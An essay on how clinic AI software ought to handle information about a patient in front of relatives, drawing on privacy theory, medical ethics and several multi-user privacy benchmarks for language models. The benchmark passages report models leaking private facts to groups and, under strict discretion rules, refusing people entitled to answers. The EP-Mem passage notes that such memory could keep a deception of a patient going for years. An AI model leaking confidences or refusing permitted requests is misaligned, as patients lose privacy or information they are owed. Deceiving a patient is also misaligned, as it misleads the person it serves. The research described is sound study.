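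The notices for Arthur and his daughter take less than a minute, but one New York physician, "counting every second of a visit", called consent plus an explanation a waste of time. A leaflet or video sent beforehand could explain most of the details, as long as the clinic also sends it to the companion. The clinic often won't know who is coming with the patient until the appointment, so the neurologist will still have to tell some people everything then.

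## What may an AI say about one person in front of another?

Consent to a recording covers what goes into the software, but not what the software may later say aloud or who may hear it. Suppose the neurologist asks the clinic's software to read out the test results, and it says, "Arthur's memory score has dropped since last year." Whether that is acceptable depends partly on whether Arthur's daughter is still in the room.

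### Contextual integrity

In her 2004 article "Privacy as Contextual Integrity", the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which somebody shared the information. Privacy is therefore different from secrecy. Patients can tell doctors embarrassing things without losing privacy, but they lose it if the doctor repeats those things to their employer.

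To judge a flow of information, one has to specify five things: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the terms on which it flows. The terms, which Nissenbaum calls the "transmission principle", might be that the recipient will keep the information confidential, that the subject has agreed, or that the law requires disclosure. A change in any of the five can make a proper flow improper. Here are the five for the sentence about Arthur's score.

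| Parameter | His daughter is in the room | She has left |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The clinic, through its software | The clinic, through its software |
| Recipient | Arthur, the neurologist and his daughter | Arthur and the neurologist |
| Subject | Arthur | Arthur |
| Type of information | A test result | A test result |
| Terms | Medical confidentiality, so she may hear it only if Arthur agrees | Medical confidentiality, which allows both to hear it |

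The answers in the second column raise no difficulty. Those in the first are acceptable only if Arthur has agreed to let his daughter hear his results, and her presence doesn't prove that he has. The neurologist could ask him in front of her, but he would find it hard to say no. It would be better to ask him before she comes in.

Contextual integrity doesn't distinguish between "Arthur, your memory score has dropped" and "Your father's memory score has dropped." Both have the same sender, recipients, subject, type of information and terms. If Arthur has agreed, the theory permits both, even though only the first is addressed to him. The clinic can use the theory to decide whether his daughter may learn the score, but not to decide whom to address. The theory also offers little guidance on what people should have to hear about themselves. Arthur is entitled to know that his condition usually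 gets worse, but that doesn't make it a good thing to say to his daughter in front of him.

### Testing models with several users

Several research groups have turned the theory into tests for language models, mostly set in offices. For *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) wrote 562 group chats with a model's help. In each, an AI speaks for one member of a team and has notes on that person's private conversations. In one example, it speaks for Daniel, whose health condition makes weekend work difficult. When a colleague asks who can take the weekend shift, the AI would ideally say that Daniel has little time at weekends, without giving the reason.

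Models leaked such secrets more often in a group than when replying to one person. Even after the researchers had told the models who shouldn't learn the secret, GPT-5.5 leaked it in 26.7 per cent of group chats and 14.2 per cent of private ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates were 23.5 and 9.9 per cent. Of seven models, only a small one leaked slightly less in groups. The models' answers to follow-up questions suggested different causes. Some small models lost track of who was in the conversation. The strongest ones tended either to misjudge what was appropriate for the whole group or to judge it correctly when asked and leak the secret anyway.

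*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) labelled every fact in 265 workplace scenarios by whether the task required it and by which people could know it. Between 79.6 and 100 per cent of runs failed, depending on the model and set-up. These figures overstate the problem, because a run also failed if the system missed a fact it needed, and a single agent shared by everybody failed by definition.

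Their breakdown of which facts leaked is more useful for a clinic. GPT-5.6 Sol, working alone with access to everything, passed on only 0.2 per cent of personal facts that had no bearing on the task, but 35.7 per cent of private details attached to a relevant fact, such as the medical appointment that explains why someone is busy at ten, and 42.9 per cent of facts that merely looked relevant. In a memory clinic nearly everything about Arthur looks relevant, so these last two kinds of leak are the ones to expect. Filtering the model's output cut inappropriate disclosures from 24.8 to about 6 per cent, but the best filter also reduced the share of necessary facts disclosed from 97 to 78 per cent.

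Telling a model to be discreet has a similar drawback. In the virtual room that Al-Ratrout and colleagues built, one person asks an agent about another who is also there. When the question concerned something the other person hadn't mentioned, one model revealed it 47.5 per cent of the time. An instruction to use only what people had said aloud cut this to 24.4 per cent, and a stricter one, calling each profile confidential, cut it to 8.8 per cent. But under the strict rule, the model answered only 20.5 per cent of questions about things the person had already said, compared with 75 per cent before. An agent following that rule might refuse to repeat to Arthur's daughter what he had just told her. One model in Muses-Bench likewise kept secrets from leaking by refusing people who were entitled to an answer.

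*Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes another approach, which is to train models to refuse questions about bystanders when instructed to. The training set has about 75,000 questions, half about a main speaker and half about a bystander. The approach would suit a café, where the people at the next table have no part in the conversation. In the clinic, software that treated the daughter as the main speaker might refuse a question about Arthur even if Arthur had asked it.

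When people speak instead of typing, the model also has to identify whose secret it is. *VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having one voice confide in an assistant and then having either the same voice or another ask about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the right decision in 76.1 per cent of the English cases when the first speaker had said something like "Let's keep this between us", and in 66.3 per cent when it had to infer that the information was private. Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, and most of the open models did no better. Newer models may well have improved.

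Oddly, in the easiest version of the test, if the speaker says to tell nobody, the correct response is to refuse everyone afterwards, including the speaker. Arthur might confide something, forget that he had, and then be unable to retrieve it.

### Can the subject hear the answer?

Most of these tests don't require considering how the answer will sound to the person it describes. In Wang and colleagues' test, the owner of a secret sometimes asks about it, but is absent when somebody else asks. Daniel belongs to the group chat but never speaks in it. Gupta and colleagues label who may receive a fact, which is different from who is present to hear it.

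In the study by Al-Ratrout and colleagues, the person being discussed is present, but the score covers only which facts the agent reveals, not how it talks about that person.

*MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in one respect, because in its leading example the person who hears the answer is also the person the secret concerns. A parent quietly asks a kitchen assistant to order a birthday present for their daughter and keep it a surprise, and the daughter then asks what the parcel is. The best models passed 85.4 per cent of such cases in English and 71.9 per cent in Mandarin. Errors in processing the audio explain only some of the failures. When the researchers replaced the audio with a transcript that named each speaker, two Gemini models still failed 10 to 22 per cent of cases in this task and a related one about authority.

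A model passes these cases by keeping the secret. Few people would object when the secret is a birthday present. But the same skill would let the clinic's software hide Arthur's diagnosis from him at his daughter's request, and a high score doesn't show that a model can tell these two requests apart.

### "He does not know it yet"

A ward round in an Austrian hospital shows how badly people can handle news that the patient hasn't heard. *„Er weiß es noch nicht“* ("He does not know it yet"; Baldt, 2022) analyses an eight-minute recording from 2018. The patient, who was 67, had been coming to the hospital with cancer for years. He did not yet know that a blood test that day had ruled out the chemotherapy he had come in for.

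A patient was talking to the doctor leading the round when a second doctor interrupted to tell the first that "he" had only 55,000 platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. A healthy count is at least 150,000. The patient said, "Pardon?" The second doctor ignored this and told his colleague that the patient didn't know yet. When the patient asked again, the lead doctor told him in ordinary language that he had too few platelets, so they would have to postpone the treatment.

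The patient got his answers because he persisted. Much later in the conversation he returned to the platelets and asked what he could do to help his body make more. He could do nothing, but his question led the doctor to reduce the drug that was damaging them most. Baldt doubts that a less confident patient would have managed this. She chose the recording because it illustrates the problem well, so it isn't evidence of how common such exchanges are.

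The doctors could easily have spoken to the patient directly. Baldt suggests that the second doctor apologise for interrupting, tell the patient his count and what it means for today's treatment, and then ask his colleague what to do next. The patient and the lead doctor would then have learned the news together. Baldt would prefer the team to share such news before entering the room. Staying silent would have been worse than interrupting, because the lead doctor would have gone on discussing a treatment that couldn't take place.

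Software that detects a low platelet count could show it on the lead doctor's screen, so that he can tell the patient himself. If it instead announces, "He has only 55,000 platelets," it repeats the second doctor's mistake.

### When a relative asks for secrecy

The case is harder when the patient has never been told the diagnosis. Suppose the neurologist has concluded that Arthur has Alzheimer's disease, and his daughter takes her aside and says, "Please don't tell him. It would finish him." A few minutes later, Arthur asks the software, "Have I got dementia?"

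His daughter's request isn't unreasonable. She has known him all her life, and he may have told her that he would rather not know. He might forget the diagnosis and hear it as new each time somebody mentions it. In many families and countries, relatives expect to hear bad news first and decide how much the patient should learn.

In a 1961 survey, about 90 per cent of American doctors said they preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When researchers asked again in 1979, 97 per cent preferred to tell them. This change poses a problem for Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, because silence apparently fitted the norms of 1961. She answers that we can also judge the norms themselves by whether they serve the purposes of the setting. If one purpose of medicine is to let patients decide about their own lives, the older norm served that purpose badly.

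That is also the main argument against the daughter's request. Arthur has decisions to make while he still can, such as who should manage his money. He probably already suspects something, and if he later finds out that everyone knew, he may stop trusting the people he most depends on.

Relatives can also be poor guides to what patients want. In Dublin in 1996, Conor Maguire and colleagues asked 100 relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease whether the patient should be told. Eighty-three said no, but 71 would have wanted to know if they had the disease themselves. Some fear that the news will severely distress the patient, but a 2008 American study by Brian Carpenter and colleagues didn't support this. It followed 90 people who came for a dementia assessment and found no significant increase in depression after they heard the results, while anxiety mostly fell. However, these people had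 chosen to be assessed, and those who dread the answer may stay away.

Doctors are usually trained to find out what patients already understand and how much they want to know before breaking bad news. This protects patients who prefer not to hear it. Britain's General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, tells them not to withhold information a patient needs for a decision merely because a relative asks. On this approach, the daughter's warning is useful evidence about Arthur, but she can't make the decision for him.

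The software should not be the one to tell Arthur that he has Alzheimer's disease. Answering "Yes" would be honest, but the software can't judge how he is taking the news or sit with him afterwards. Answering "No" would be a lie, and changing the subject would also mislead him. It could say, "That's a question for the neurologist, Arthur. Shall I ask her to talk to you about it before you go?" He may guess the answer from this, so the neurologist must be ready to talk to him straight away.

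*EP-Mem* (2026) proposes a memory for AI agents that records who knows the truth about each fact, who must not learn it, and who has heard a cover story instead. A clinic could use such a record to protect Arthur for an hour or so, by stopping its software from revealing a diagnosis before the neurologist has spoken to him. It could also use the record to deceive him for years, by keeping a lie consistent from one visit to the next more reliably than any daughter could.

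### A teenager with a parent in the room

Addressing a patient directly can harm her when she wants to keep something from the person beside her. Suppose a 15-year-old with stomach pain comes to a clinic with her mother, and the software asks its standard questions aloud. When it asks the girl, "Could you be pregnant?", it addresses the right person and lets her answer for herself. But she must now tell her mother the truth, lie to the clinic, or hesitate in a way her mother will notice.

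The patient's mother may not know the answer if the software asks her. Skipping the question avoids embarrassment, but the doctor may then miss a pregnancy.

The standard advice to doctors is to see teenagers alone for part of the visit. The General Medical Council tells doctors to make clear that young people can see them without a parent, and warns that even a chaperone may discourage them from being frank. Doing this with every teenager helps, because a girl who has something to say then doesn't have to ask to be seen alone. The doctor should also explain to the teenager and parent at the start what will stay private and what won't, such as a risk of serious harm.

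A promise of confidentiality makes people somewhat more willing to talk. In a 1997 trial, Carol Ford and colleagues had 562 Californian high-school students listen to a recorded visit to a doctor. About 47 per cent of those who heard the doctor promise confidentiality, with or without exceptions, said they would be willing to talk about sensitive matters such as sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 39 per cent of those who heard no promise. The share who said they would come back rose more, from 53 to 67 per cent. However, the students were judging an imaginary visit, and even with the promise, more than half did not say they would be willing to talk about sensitive matters.

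Parents also have a case for being told. The mother is responsible for her daughter, may have to arrange the treatment, and could help with a problem she knew about. If a 12-year-old is hurting herself, keeping it from her parents may be dangerous. These are reasons to limit confidentiality and to encourage the girl to tell her mother with the doctor's help, but they don't justify software forcing the matter by asking in front of both of them.

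If the software keeps recording after the mother leaves the room and puts the girl's answers in a summary her mother can open online, the time alone hasn't kept those answers private. The clinic needs to decide where the record of the private conversation will go before that conversation begins.

### A companion who may be dangerous

In the tests of language models, the worst result of a leak is that somebody learns a secret, but if a patient's companion is abusing her, a leak could lead to violence on the way home.

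Suppose a woman comes in with a broken wrist, and her husband answers every question for her. Software designed to favour direct address might ask her, "Do you feel safe at home?" She can hardly say no with him sitting there. He would also learn from the question that the clinic suspects him, and he might make sure she doesn't come back. Asking him about her would be no better. Not raising the subject in front of him is safest for the moment, but if nobody does anything more, she goes home with him and the clinic has missed a chance to help.

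Clinicians are therefore advised to ask about violence by a partner, but only in private. The World Health Organization's 2013 guidelines list a private setting among the minimum conditions for asking women about it. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the NHS, also tells staff to ask one to one, somewhere the person feels safe. If a woman doesn't speak the doctor's language, the clinic should find a professional interpreter and not let her husband translate.

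Getting the patient alone may require tact, or even a pretext. If the clinic always examines patients by themselves, a nurse can honestly say so, and the routine also avoids accusing innocent companions. Software that only counted who answered the questions might have classed the wife in Rome, who spoke for her husband after his tongue surgery, as controlling. Most people who do a lot of the talking for a patient are helping, but a transcript may not distinguish them from the few who are not.

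Secrecy here protects the subject from her companion, whereas Arthur's daughter wanted to keep something from the subject. A husband's request to stay with his wife, or to know what she said, deserves much less weight than the daughter's, because granting it could endanger his wife. The clinic's duty to be honest with him is also weak. It should avoid lying to him, but it doesn't have to tell him what it suspects.

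Software can reveal those suspicions in writing, by putting "possible domestic abuse" on a screen the husband can see, in a summary he collects from the printer, or in a text message to a phone he checks. It should send any such concern only to the clinician, unless the patient has said that it is safe to send it to her phone. The same precautions apply to Arthur. Someone who depends on a relative for meals and money may be unable to complain about her in front of her, and the relatives who held back in the Emory interviews had a much milder version of his problem. The neurologist should see him alone for a few minutes as a matter of routine, without treating his daughter as a suspect.

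### A child within earshot

Some secrets are harmless, and a listener may be better off not knowing the truth. For example, when a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, OpenAI wants its model to protect the belief of a child who may be listening.

The model can avoid lying by talking about what children do with the tooth and what they hope to find under the pillow. Telling a listening six-year-old that the tooth fairy is only a story would be honest, but it would take that decision away from her parents. Refusing might be the worst answer, since "I can't discuss that" would make most six-year-olds suspicious. An adult who really wants to know can ask again.

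One can argue for plain honesty even here, since children often ask because they have begun to doubt, and some parents would rather answer truthfully. But the model has no information about which kind of parent this is, and very little depends on the answer, because the child has no decision to make about the tooth fairy and will find out in a year or two. Arthur, by contrast, has decisions to make about his dementia, and later he may not be able to make them. His daughter's wish to protect him may feel to her just like a parent's, but it has much less authority.

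Unlike the tooth-fairy question, some questions are about the child who overhears them. Suppose a mother asks the device in her kitchen, "Is he too fat for his age?" while her eight-year-old son is eating breakfast. If the device answers her, he hears a machine judge his body. If it addresses him ("You're heavier than most eight-year-old boys"), it draws him into a conversation he probably doesn't want to be part of. If it says nothing, his mother may repeat the question more loudly.

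Paediatricians would normally measure the boy first, and they can speak to the parent separately. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that they use neutral words such as "weight" and "body mass index" when discussing the result. The device could say, "His doctor can check how he's growing," which is true and gives the boy nothing to brood on. It could then send the mother a fuller answer to read after he has left for school.
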